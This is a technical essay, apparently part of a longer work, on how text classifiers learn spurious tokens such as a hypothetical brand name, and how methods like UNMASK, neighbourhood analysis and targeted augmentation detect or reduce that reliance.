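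The kitchen results are the closest real counterpart to Orvella. Comparing kitchen reviews with electronics reviews flagged the brand names Cuisinart, Pyrex, Breville and Zojirushi. But the comparison would miss a brand with the same reputation in both datasets. If Orvella also sold well-liked headphones, its name would matter to the classifier in both and look like a genuine sign of praise. The opposite error, treating a genuine opinion word as spurious, affects words such as "delicious", which rarely occur outside restaurant reviews.

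The replacement step is meant to correct that second error, on the assumption that a prediction based on a genuine word will stay the same when a synonym replaces the word. In one example from Wang and colleagues, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive, but the awkward grammar of the edited text, "loaf I made fresh", may have contributed. Brand names have no synonyms, and competitors' names carry their own reputations.

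With only one dataset, a builder can look for near-identical contexts within it. Wang and Culotta used BERT to encode the five words on either side of a target word, then found the most similar context in a sentence without that word. With positive sentences labeled +1 and negative ones -1, they estimated the word's effect as the average difference between the labels of the matched sentences. For example, "under the direction of Spielberg" matched "under the direction of Kevin". Both came from positive sentences, so the pair contributed 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so that pair contributed 2.

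This works only if the surrounding words convey the opinion. Suppose the matched contexts express no opinion, as in "arrived on Tuesday, it's the Orvella". The average label is (180 - 20)/200 = 0.8 for Orvella reviews and (320 - 480)/800 = -0.2 for the rival's. The estimated effect would be 1.0, half the maximum, even though the name determines none of the labels.

Wang and Culotta reduced this problem by making the estimate one of several inputs to a small classifier, along with others such as how close the matches were. To train it, they labelled between 113 and 264 words in each of four datasets as spurious or genuine. The classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one 66% to 82% of the time. When they trained it on one dataset and applied it to another, the range was 70% to 74%, so a team could reuse its labelled words. In the classifier for film reviews, the average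 closeness of the matches had a larger coefficient than the estimated effect (1.3 against 0.8). Many of the mistakes were on genuine words too rare to have good matches.

A third method examines the model's internal representation of each word, or *embedding*. A language model gives similar embeddings to words it treats alike, so a word's nearest neighbours are a rough guide to how the model interprets it. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares these neighbours before and after training RoBERTa on Amazon reviews filtered so that "movie" appeared with negative labels and "book" with positive ones. Before this training, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted", while those of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable".

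The accompanying spurious score compares a word's 100 nearest neighbours before training with its 100 nearest neighbours after training, and measures how much the average predicted probability of one class differs between the two sets. In the model trained on filtered reviews, "movie" scored 67.4 and "film", which the filtering had not targeted, scored 0.03. In a model trained on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored 0.09. In a set of online comments that had not been altered, the most suspicious word was "Canada", whose neighbours changed during training from "Spain" and "Australia" to insults.

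Human annotators agreed that 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words in SST-2 were spurious, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues reported. The figures were 40% for Amazon reviews and 43% for the online comments, so most of the flagged words in those two datasets were false alarms. The annotators' judgments are also open to question, because they accepted "not" as spurious in SST-2 although it is a causal token. They had to say whether the word itself was causally related to the label, which makes it easy to overlook words that affect the label only in combination with others.

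The neighbourhood results also suggest preventing training from changing the word associations the model has already learned. On Amazon reviews that all contained "movie" or "book", ordinary training on the filtered data reached 53.3% accuracy, close to chance. Adding a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their original values raised this to 91.3%, while accuracy on reviews with the original bias fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%. This remedy depends on the original model having no harmful associations with the word, which is a safer assumption for "movie" than for a famous brand.

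None of these searches directly tests whether the correct label would change if the text were edited. Joshi and colleagues' probabilities of necessity and sufficiency do, but estimating them requires people to label edited texts. It is sensible to use an automatic search to shortlist words and then have people check them.

### Editing the text and measuring the change

A model may ignore a spurious token, or rely on it too weakly to affect any decision. The direct test is to change the token without changing the rest of the text or its correct label, then compare the model's predictions before and after.

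The additive classifier from the Orvella example gave the mildly negative Orvella review, whose other words add up to log-odds of -1.0, a 77% chance of being positive. Replacing Orvella with the rival's name brings the total log-odds to -1.41 and the probability to 20%, a drop of 57 points that reverses the decision. In an enthusiastic review where the other words give log-odds of 4.0, the same swap lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 97.3%. The classifier gives the brand the same weight in both reviews, but the other words in the second are so positive that the swap barely changes the probability. A tester who tried only emphatic reviews could easily conclude that the classifier ignored brand names.

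Necessity and sufficiency are also useful when applied to the model's predictions instead of the correct labels. Necessity is then the share of positive predictions on Orvella reviews that turn negative when the rival's name replaces "Orvella". Sufficiency is the share of negative predictions on the rival's reviews that turn positive when "Orvella" replaces the rival's name. In the additive classifier, both kinds of reversal happen only when the other words give log-odds between -2.20 and 0.41, so the two scores depend on the name's weight and on how many reviews are lukewarm. Both probabilities are close to zero for the correct labels, so any substantial score for the model is a sign of a shortcut.

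### How UNMASK works

UNMASK, the system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the sequence from correlation to edit. On MultiNLI it ran as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed superficial patterns. It wrote each one as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any text. One such test checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. This step produced 625 candidates.
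2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each test matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates and broken tests, 172 were left.
3. The system looked for correlations with Fisher's exact test in 70% of the examples and repeated the test on the other 30%. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The ten best combined a high odds ratio with broad coverage of a label and reliable prediction of it.
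4. A screening step examined texts in which a pattern was present but pointed to the wrong label. It kept the pattern if the model chose that label more often than it did in texts without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edited texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checked that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B assigned a label to the edited text without seeing the original one. GPT-4o tried again if either check failed.
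6. The system counted a pattern as one that the model relied on if removing it lowered the average predicted probability of the associated label by more than three points, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

The language models cost about $10 to run. Because the patterns are written as code, the same test can search the data, check the edits and later sort the training examples into groups. The search can also cover text length, or words shared between two sentences, which counts of single words can't express. But tone, topic and style can't be written as a line of code.

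The last step confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these were the same in all three training runs of each model. Word overlap had the largest effect. When an edit left the premise and hypothesis with at most two words in common, the predicted probability of entailment fell by an average of 15.0 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. The three patterns that affected only BERT were all combinations that pointed to contradiction, such as "and" or "but" in the premise with "never" or "always" in the hypothesis.

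All ten patterns had passed the screening step for both models, but the edits did not confirm four of them as shortcuts for RoBERTa. A model can choose a label too often on texts that contain a pattern because of something else those texts have in common.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combined a word such as "always" or "every" in the premise with one such as "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the edit test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the pattern. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. Only 27 distinct examples had usable edits, and they calculate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 for negation, which was tested on 421 examples.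 The result more safely shows only that the test could not confirm reliance on this pattern.

### How far to trust the edits

An edit test is valid only if the edit keeps the correct label. One person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept it (49 of 50 on online comments and 45 of 50 on MultiNLI). The five failures on MultiNLI were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

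Even a few such errors could matter, because a good model should respond to them. If 10% of the edits really removed a contradiction and the model's probability of contradiction fell from 100% to 0% on each, the average probability would drop by 10 points even if the model used no shortcut. This example is extreme, but the drop is larger than the 7.9 points measured for negation. The audit included only five edits per pattern, too few to show whether errors were concentrated in the patterns with small effects.

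An edit can also pass the code check without removing what the pattern was meant to capture. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the premise is that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies this with "neither" and "no one". The edited hypothesis uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. It passes because the test for negation uses a fixed list of words that includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". A change in prediction after this edit would show that the model responds to particular words, but not that it responds to negation in general.

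The system also usually removed several patterns at once when they occurred in the same text, as in the temple edit, which removed four. Each pattern's measured effect may therefore include the effects of the others, and Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as an upper bound. A single brand name is easier to test because a tester can swap it without changing any other word.

### Sentiment words and insults

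UNMASK found ten patterns in the film reviews and ten in SST-2, mostly opinion words such as "superb", "excellent" or "worst". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for an edit test, and none of those passed. The average drop in probability was 0.67 points on the film reviews and 0.26 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right result, since opinion words correlate with the label because they express it.

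BERT may still rely on "superb" despite this result. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edited review still contained praise in other words, and a model that responds to praise should give it the same score. The film reviews averaged 231 tokens, so removing a word or two left plenty of other evidence. A real dependence could then produce a change of less than three points, as in the enthusiastic Orvella review. SST-2 sentences are short, but no pattern covered more than 3.1% of the sentences with its label, or about 78 of 2,500. The experiment also used one training run of one model.

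The results for toxic comments make the explanation harder to accept. UNMASK also searched CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest effect of all ten patterns. Under that explanation, the effect should have been small, because insults express toxicity much as "superb" expresses praise. Perhaps a comment that remains toxic without its insult is hard for BERT to classify, while a review without "superb" is still easy. Either way, the test measures how much a prediction depends on certain words when the label stays fixed, but it can't determine whether those words are spurious.

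The sentiment result doesn't rule out that a classifier relies on a brand name, because every pattern that reached the edit test was made of evaluative words, with no names of directors, actors or products. Anyone who suspects a particular name has to add it to the list of candidates by hand.

### Finding groups and retraining

Six of the ten CivilComments patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. These patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's annotators had marked (all but "male" and "female"), even though the system never saw those annotations. PMI ranks words by how strongly they are tied to toxicity, so its top ten were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. Identity terms are less strongly tied to toxicity but more dangerous, because a classifier that relies on them will flag harmless comments by or about people in those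 groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to reduce BERT's reliance on them. They divided the training comments into groups by label and by the presence of each pattern, and drew equal numbers from each group. They retrained only BERT's last layer on this balanced sample. They did the same with patterns from simpler searches. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
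|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| High-PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language-model proposals without statistical tests | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 90.99% |

Earlier work that formed the groups from human annotations had reached 70.1%, so automatically found patterns worked about as well as manual labels. The statistical tests seem to have helped a good deal. The edit test helped less, since BERT scored 70.67% with all ten patterns and 71.84% without the one that failed a stricter edit test, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

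The advantage over PMI depends on the method of retraining. In a *product of experts*, a small model that is given only the suspicious patterns trains alongside the main model, so the main model gains little from learning what those patterns already explain. With this method, UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.96%, against 69.34% for the PMI words. Compared with the simpler searches, UNMASK made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. The classifier had become less likely to label a comment toxic when it mentioned an identity, which reduces false accusations but lets more abuse go undetected.

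On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer made BERT rely less on the patterns, cutting the average effect of removing them by 62%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 62.07% to 37.93%. A classifier that relies less on a shortcut is therefore not necessarily better. The product of experts did better, with 71.26% on the worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the last layer failed because the MultiNLI patterns are spread across three labels in a way that a single layer cannot separate.

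Deleting the suspicious words can have a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where most surgeons were men. Their search found nine of the twelve gendered words that an earlier study had listed as improper evidence. Masking shortcut words during training narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.48 points to 0.86, but it did so by lowering accuracy on women from 99.50% to 92.40%. Accuracy on men also fell, from 94.02% to 93.26%.

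### How little it takes to create a shortcut

The strongest demonstration that a trivial token can control a model's predictions comes from Mateos Salles and colleagues. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a large model for a new task that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the *rank* determines how many. Before training, they inserted one date at a random place in every training text of one class and in none of the other. They then inserted a date in all 25,000 test texts, regardless of class.

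| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without inserted dates in training | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date tied to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date tied to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One token therefore sent at least about 98% of the predictions to a single class. Mateos Salles and colleagues report the same vulnerability with country names and HTML tags inserted anywhere in the text, in models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Grammar correctors and paraphrasing programs did not reliably remove the inserted tokens, and sometimes treated names and numbers as part of the meaning.

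The intervention changed each text only slightly, but the date appeared in 100% of one class and 0% of the other, so it predicted the training labels perfectly. "Orvella" predicts the correct label only nine times out of ten, so other words still help the model fit the training labels. The closest natural equivalent to the date is a formatting error or template found in only one source of the data, such as a leftover tag in every complaint from a particular web form.

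Mateos Salles and colleagues also inserted the token into smaller shares of the texts. With one token per text, models still came to rely on it when 25% to 50% of the texts contained it, and a higher adapter rank strengthened that reliance. When half of the texts were affected and inserted tokens made up 10% of each, a higher rank generally weakened the reliance. Developers therefore can't assume that either a smaller or a larger adapter is safer.

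Unusually concentrated attention is a proposed warning sign that can be checked without knowing the token. A model that relies on one word spreads its attention less evenly, and the recommendation is to investigate if its attention entropy stays below 95% of a clean model's. However, a builder with contaminated data may not have a clean model for comparison. Once there is a shortlist of suspected tokens, swapping or deleting them is a more direct test.

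### Which of two clues a model learns

As with the film reviews that ended in exclamation marks, a tester can tell which of two clues a model has learned only from texts where the clues disagree. In the additive Orvella classifier, the brand name's influence can be measured by how much contrary evidence is needed to overrule it. The other words must bring the log-odds below -2.20 before the classifier labels a review that names Orvella as negative. For a neural network, a tester could estimate the same point by adding increasingly severe complaints to an Orvella review until the prediction changes.

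HANS applies this principle to inference, with difficult examples in which the shared words suggest entailment but the grammar rules it out. Ravuru and Srivastava report separate results for three types:

| Type of non-entailment | Example of premise and hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | "The judge saw the lawyer" / "The lawyer saw the judge" | 9.5% | 80.5% |
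| Hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise | "The dog near the child slept" / "The child slept" | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | "If the dog barked, the child woke" / "The dog barked" | 5.3% | 40.7% |

BERT nearly always follows the shared words. RoBERTa usually follows the grammar when the words change places, but more often follows the shared words in the other two types. Whether RoBERTa uses the overlap shortcut depends on how hard the competing clue is to detect.

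A model's reliance on spurious tokens also depends on the task. With ordinary training, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 9.2 points higher than BERT's on MultiNLI but 3.3 points lower on CivilComments. Although RoBERTa is the better-trained model and was less easily misled by negation words, mentions of identity misled it more than they did BERT. Developers who switch models therefore have to repeat the edit tests, even if the training data stay the same.

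## Why augmentations that work on images often fail on text

If edit tests show that a classifier relies on a brand name, its builder can try to remove the shortcut by training on altered copies of the data. The alteration must leave the correct label unchanged, or the model will learn wrong answers. It must also break the link between the brand name and the label, because otherwise the brand name will predict the label as well as it did before.

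Many augmentations meet only the first condition. Suppose the shop copies all 1,000 reviews and replaces some words in the copies with synonyms. Orvella now appears in 360 positive and 40 negative reviews, so 90% of its reviews are still positive and its token weight remains 2.20. Copying only the 200 Orvella reviews under the rival's name, with the same labels, helps but isn't enough. The rival then has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, but Orvella still has 180 and 20. The link disappears only if the shop also copies the rival's reviews under Orvella's name, which gives each brand 500 reviews of each kind.

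Researchers call the first condition *label preservation*. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) notes that many operations probably but not certainly preserve the label. It adds that many researchers also accept operations that change the correct label, as long as the copy is relabeled to match.

### Symmetries and backgrounds

A photograph of a cow still shows a cow after a mirror flip, a modest crop or a change of brightness. These operations follow known symmetries, because what an object is doesn't depend on where the photographer stood or how strong the light was. A developer can therefore apply one rule to every image without inspecting them. But flipping a photograph doesn't remove the background. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, the classifier can still use the grass to identify cows.

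To break that link, the developer has to change the background, which is feasible because the animal and the background occupy different pixels. A segmentation program marks the animal's pixels, and the developer can then cut the animal out and paste it onto another scene.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied which parts of an image's background augmentation should change. One of their datasets, iWildCam, contains wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, and the classifier has to name the species at cameras it has never seen. The number of trees behind the animal and the habitat both vary from camera to camera. The number of trees doesn't help identify the species at a new camera, but the habitat does, because a camera in a Guatemalan forest is very unlikely to record an African elephant. Habitat can even be necessary when the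 animal is blurred or half hidden.

Gao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of augmentation on this basis. A *generic* augmentation, such as a flip, changes features unrelated to the camera. A *domain-invariant* augmentation randomizes everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. A *targeted* augmentation randomizes the incidental differences between cameras but keeps the habitat. For iWildCam, they pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species.

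They did something similar for two other datasets. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, and the classifier has to detect tumours at a new hospital, where the tissue stain may look different. The targeted augmentation varies the stain colour but not the shapes of the cells. BirdCalls contains sound recordings, and the augmentation pastes each bird's call into another recording from the same region.

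The table gives results on unseen cameras, hospitals and microphones. The Camelyon17 figures are accuracy, and the others are macro F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one score per species and averages those scores. MixUp blends two examples and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotation and contrast changes.

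| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| MixUp | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | not applied |
| Best generic method | 33.3 (RandAugment) | 75.3 (RandAugment) | 31.8 (random frequency filters) |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | not applied | 33.7 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation was best on all three datasets, but only part of its advantage came from keeping the habitat. On iWildCam, pasting animals onto any background gained 4.5 points over no augmentation, and choosing suitable backgrounds added another 1.8. On BirdCalls, the corresponding gains were 5.9 and 4.1 points. Even without matching the background to the habitat, swapping it worked better than the best generic method.

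Gao and colleagues also explain mathematically why generic augmentation falls short. They analyse a linear model trained on unlimited images from *D* cameras, whose surroundings vary along *p* features. Let *E* be the extra error of a model that ignores the surroundings, compared with the best possible linear model. If *D* is smaller than *p*, a model trained without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least *E*(1 − *D*/*p*). Generic augmentation does not lower this bound, because it varies the images from each camera but adds no new cameras.

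The simulated surroundings had 5 useful features and 500 spurious ones. With 50 cameras, the bound is *E*(1 − 50/505), or 90% of *E*, so the model gets at most a tenth of the benefit the surroundings could offer. With so few cameras, incidental details coincide with particular habitats by chance, and more photographs from the same cameras only repeat the same coincidences. Targeted augmentation leaves just the 5 useful features to learn, and once there are enough cameras, its extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *D*)/*D*. A classifier trained on reviews from a handful of shops faces a similar problem, since each shop has its own brands, slogans and page templates.

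### Image generators

Given a written description, an image generator can try to turn a cartoon into a photograph or make a wooden object look like metal, which cutting and pasting can't do. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) edited training images with the generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a sketch of an elephant". They then trained classifiers on one kind of image and tested them on others. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 54.8% with ordinary training, 55.9% with the best of ten older augmentation methods, and about 61% with each of four ways of writing prompts for the generator.

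The generator may have an unfair advantage because the web images it was trained on probably included pictures like those in the tests. Yuan and colleagues addressed this on one benchmark by never asking the generator for the style of the test images. Accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training. On another benchmark, however, retrieving matching images from the generator's training data worked better than any generation method they tried. Some of the improvement may therefore come from additional images rather than from controlled changes to existing ones.

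Their tests of specific spurious features support the second condition more directly. They measured how much classifiers relied on the background, on texture, and on the link between gender and hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The older methods helped mainly when their operations happened to alter the feature being tested. PixMix, for example, blends images with fractal patterns, which changes their texture, but it left classifiers more reliant on the link between gender and hair colour than ordinary training did. The generator reduced all three kinds of reliance because the prompts could name the feature to change. Retrieval was less effective than most of the generative methods in these tests.

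Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB* (short for Diffusion Driven Balancing), keep the background and change the object. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The procedure makes the missing combinations as follows:

1. It takes a few dozen images of each class and learns an artificial word that represents the class to the generator.
2. It selects the images that an ordinarily trained classifier finds easiest, since these are likely to show the usual pairing, such as a waterbird over water.
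3. A segmentation program marks the bird, and the generator repaints that area as a bird of the other class. The water stays, and the label changes to "landbird".
4. It discards the image if the classifier still gives the old class its usual probability, or if the repainted area contributes too little to the new class.
5. It retrains the classifier on the original and generated images together.

The other two datasets in the table are CelebA, where blond hair correlates with being a woman, and MetaShift, where dogs appear with benches and bicycles while cats appear with beds and sofas.

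| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DDB | Average, ordinary training | Average, DDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| CelebA | 42.2% | 85.8% | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| MetaShift | 67.0% | 81.2% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

These are large improvements in worst-group accuracy, although average accuracy on CelebA fell by 8.7 points. Retraining only the last layer on a balanced sample of real images worked as well as generating new ones, or better, on two datasets, with worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. On MetaShift it reached only 72.8%, and generation had a clear advantage.

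When the procedure tried to turn 400 dog photographs into cats, its filter discarded 299 of the results, largely because the dog in the original was tiny or missing. Skipping this filter lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 85.8% to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from filtering, but they were changing styles and backgrounds, and a poor background does not make the label wrong the way a failed attempt to turn a dog into a cat does.

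### The nearest operations on text

Wang (2023) points out in *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* that a developer can rotate, crop or recolour an image by a fixed rule and assume that it still shows the same object. Replacing and shuffling words by a fixed rule does not reliably produce a paraphrase. The table pairs five image operations with their closest text equivalents, each with a review on which the text version fails.

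| Image operation | Nearest text operation | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Keep only part of the text | "I wanted to love this kettle, but it leaks" becomes "I wanted to love this kettle" | The label breaks, because the complaint is gone |
| Flip | Change the word order | "Solid, not flimsy" becomes "Flimsy, not solid" | The label breaks |
| Colour jitter | Replace words with synonyms | "My Orvella kettle is great" becomes "My Orvella kettle is excellent" | The shortcut survives |
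| Background swap | Replace the brand name | "My Orvella has a superb Vellatherm base" becomes the same sentence with the rival's name | The shortcut survives in "Vellatherm", a trade name that only Orvella uses |
| Mixing two images | Join parts of two texts and average their labels | "I expected leaks, but it's perfect" and "I expected perfection, but it leaks" become "I expected leaks, but it leaks" | The label breaks, because a plain complaint is marked half positive |

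To avoid distorting an image, a developer can change its brightness by 1% instead of 20%. Text edits can't be scaled down this way because tokens are discrete, and there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "great". Even an edit that a reader would barely notice can greatly change a model's output. In an example that Bayer and colleagues reproduce, a news classifier gave an article about the South African township of Soweto a 57% probability of being world news. After "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier gave a 95% probability to science and technology.

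A model represents a text internally as numbers, which developers can change by any amount. But the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any actual sentence, so nobody can read the result to check whether the label still holds.

A single word can also reverse a text's meaning. Bayer and colleagues note that replacing a name often leaves the sentiment label intact, while adding words at random could insert a "not". Wang edited only 10% to 20% of the words in each text, reasoning that more edits would change more labels. Editing so few words also leaves most spurious tokens in place. Deleting a random 10% of the words removes "Orvella" from about one copy in ten. Deleting half of the words removes it from half the copies, but also removes half of the "nots". Of the copies that still contain the name, 90% are still positive, so random deletion makes the shortcut rarer but no less reliable.

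### When the brand is more than its name

Swapping the brand name in both directions broke the link between "Orvella" and the label, but a brand also has product names, slogans and typical customers. Suppose half of the Orvella reviews mention the Vellatherm base, 90 of them positive and 10 negative, and none of the rival's reviews do. Before augmentation, "Vellatherm" added nothing for a classifier that already used the brand name, because 90% of Orvella reviews were positive whether or not they mentioned the base.

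After the two-way swap, every review appears once under each brand, and "Vellatherm" occurs in 180 positive and 20 negative reviews. Its token weight is ln(0.18/0.02) = 2.20, the same weight "Orvella" had before the swap. Because the brand name no longer predicts the label, training now pushes the classifier to use the trade name. After the recall, it will misclassify the reviews that mention the base, and a test that swaps only the brand name would not detect the problem. In a photograph, one mask separates the animal from everything else in the scene, but no comparable tool marks every word in a review that points to the manufacturer.

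The same token can also be spurious in one sentence and causal in another. In a dataset of toxic comments, "Christians" has no effect on the correct label of "Christians are meeting in the park on Sunday". But it makes "Christians should be in prison" toxic, since "Burglars should be in prison" is unobjectionable. Deleting the names of religious groups from every comment would remove a spurious cue from the first sentence, but it would also remove the insult from the second. Likewise, a rule that swaps every brand name would spoil comparisons such as "This kettle is no Orvella".

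Photographs can have this problem too, since the background of an iWildCam picture contains both the useful habitat and incidental trees. Gao and colleagues handled this by restricting which backgrounds they used. A developer can also restrict text edits, for example by replacing a religious group only with another religious group. But a rule that distinguishes a brand under review from one used for comparison has to depend on what the sentence means.

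### Edits that leave traces

Careless edits also produce text unlike the text the classifier will be used on, which can preserve the shortcut. Suppose the rival's name begins with a consonant, and a program swaps the two names without changing the words around them. The edited copies of the rival's reviews then contain "a Orvella", while the original Orvella reviews contain "an Orvella". Each brand name is now evenly balanced between positive and negative reviews, but 90% of the reviews containing "an Orvella" are still positive, compared with 40% of those containing "a Orvella".

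A neural network that processes words in context can learn to rely on the name only when "an" comes before it. Customers nearly always write "an Orvella", so the augmentation then has no effect on how the classifier handles real reviews that use the phrase. A test built with the same program would miss part of the problem because its edited reviews contain the same mistake.

Wang tried to avoid unnatural text by producing at least twenty times as many edited versions as needed and keeping those that a statistical model of word sequences rated most likely, but this made little difference to the results. Such a filter can detect unusual wording, but it can't detect that an edit has changed the label, because "This kettle is not good" is as natural a sentence as "This kettle is very good".

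### What pretrained models already know

Simple edits may also add little to what a pretrained model has already learned. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Bayer and colleagues, found that many augmentation methods do not improve large pretrained language models, because these models already give the same answers under many such changes. They suggest that augmentation helps only if it creates linguistic patterns the model has not seen before.

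That would explain why adding synonyms achieves little, but the brand shortcut can still do harm. A model can treat "great" and "excellent" alike and still learn from the shop's reviews that the word "Orvella" predicts praise.

Pretraining also reduces the gains from augmentation on images. Varying the stain colour raised accuracy at new hospitals by 25.3 points for a network that started from random parameters. For CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, the gain was 1.1 points, from 96.0% to 97.1%. On iWildCam, CLIP gained 2.0 points from the background swap, compared with 6.3 for a smaller network pretrained on a standard set of labelled photographs. Part of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore come from comparing image models that had little or no pretraining with extensively pretrained language models.

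### What the WILDS comparison tested

WILDS is a collection of datasets for testing classifiers under shifts such as new hospitals, cameras or customers. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and compared ways of using them. They augmented some of the image data with RandAugment and Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image. The table gives performance under the shift for ordinary training, which uses no unlabelled data. Each dataset has its own measure, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

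| Dataset | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal species) | 30.6 | 32.2 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | 33.7 | 34.8 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 70.8 | 82.0 |
| PovertyMap (wealth of an area in satellite images) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GlobalWheat (locating heads of wheat) | 50.5 | Not tried, because it would change the labels |
| OGB-MolPCBA (activity of molecules) | 28.3 | Not tried, because methods for molecules were undeveloped |
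| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 66.6 | Not tried, because it was less standard for text |
| Amazon (star ratings) | 54.2 | Not tried, because it was less standard for text |

The benchmark therefore offers no evidence that text augmentation fails under distribution shift. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that methods for text existed and explain that they were not in common use. The image results also do not show that augmentation works in general. The gains on iWildCam and FMoW were about as large as the variation between training runs, and PovertyMap gained nothing. The only large improvement was on Camelyon17, where the spurious feature is the difference in staining between hospitals, which RandAugment's generic colour changes happen to imitate.

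Text has no standard augmentation method, so Sagawa and colleagues also could not test some of the more successful ways of using unlabelled data on text, including Noisy Student and SwAV. In Noisy Student, one classifier labels the new images and a second learns to give the same labels to heavily altered versions of them. This reached 86.7% on Camelyon17. SwAV, which trains a network to represent altered views of an image in similar ways, reached 91.4%. On both text datasets, they tested two methods that need no augmentation: training on the classifier's own predictions, and further training at filling in missing words. Neither clearly improved on ordinary training. They scored 66.9% and 65.7% on CivilComments, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training, and 52.3% and 53.9% on Amazon, compared with 54.2%.

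### Where the contrast breaks down

Image operations are not always safe either. Yuan and colleagues point out that rotating a handwritten 6 far enough turns it into a 9. Changing the colour of a photograph is harmless if the label is "cow", but not if it is "blond". In wheat detection, the label is a set of boxes around the heads of wheat, so cropping the image can cut some of them off. With sound, SpecAugment, a standard method that blanks out parts of a recording, lowered the BirdCalls score from 27.8 to 22.8, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it may damage the call itself. A developer therefore has to check the first condition against the task for any type of data. But a rule that is safe for one photograph of a cow is usually safe for the next, while whether a word can safely be deleted depends on the sentence.

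Some edits are easier to make in text than in images. A search for "Orvella" finds every correctly spelled occurrence, and replacing it leaves the rest of the review unchanged. Changing an object in a photograph takes a segmentation program and a generator, and either can fail, as happened with the discarded cats. If the spurious feature is a single name, as with the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues inserted into film reviews, a careful swap can meet both conditions with almost no effort.

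Language models have also narrowed the gap between image and text augmentation for features that spread over many words. A developer can now ask one to rewrite an Orvella review to be about the rival's kettle, changing the trade names and grammar but keeping the customer's opinion. This is much closer than a word swap to replacing an image's whole background. A full rewrite is also more likely to soften a complaint or drop a "not", so the developer still has to check the labels of the rewritten reviews.

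## What general-purpose text augmentation does and does not fix

A builder would only think to rewrite an Orvella review so that it describes the rival's kettle if they already suspected that the brand name was spurious. General-purpose augmentation doesn't require such a suspicion, and the same program can alter film reviews, news articles or complaints. But because it has no information about which token is spurious, it will usually leave that token alone or change it equally often in positive and negative texts.

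### How the methods work

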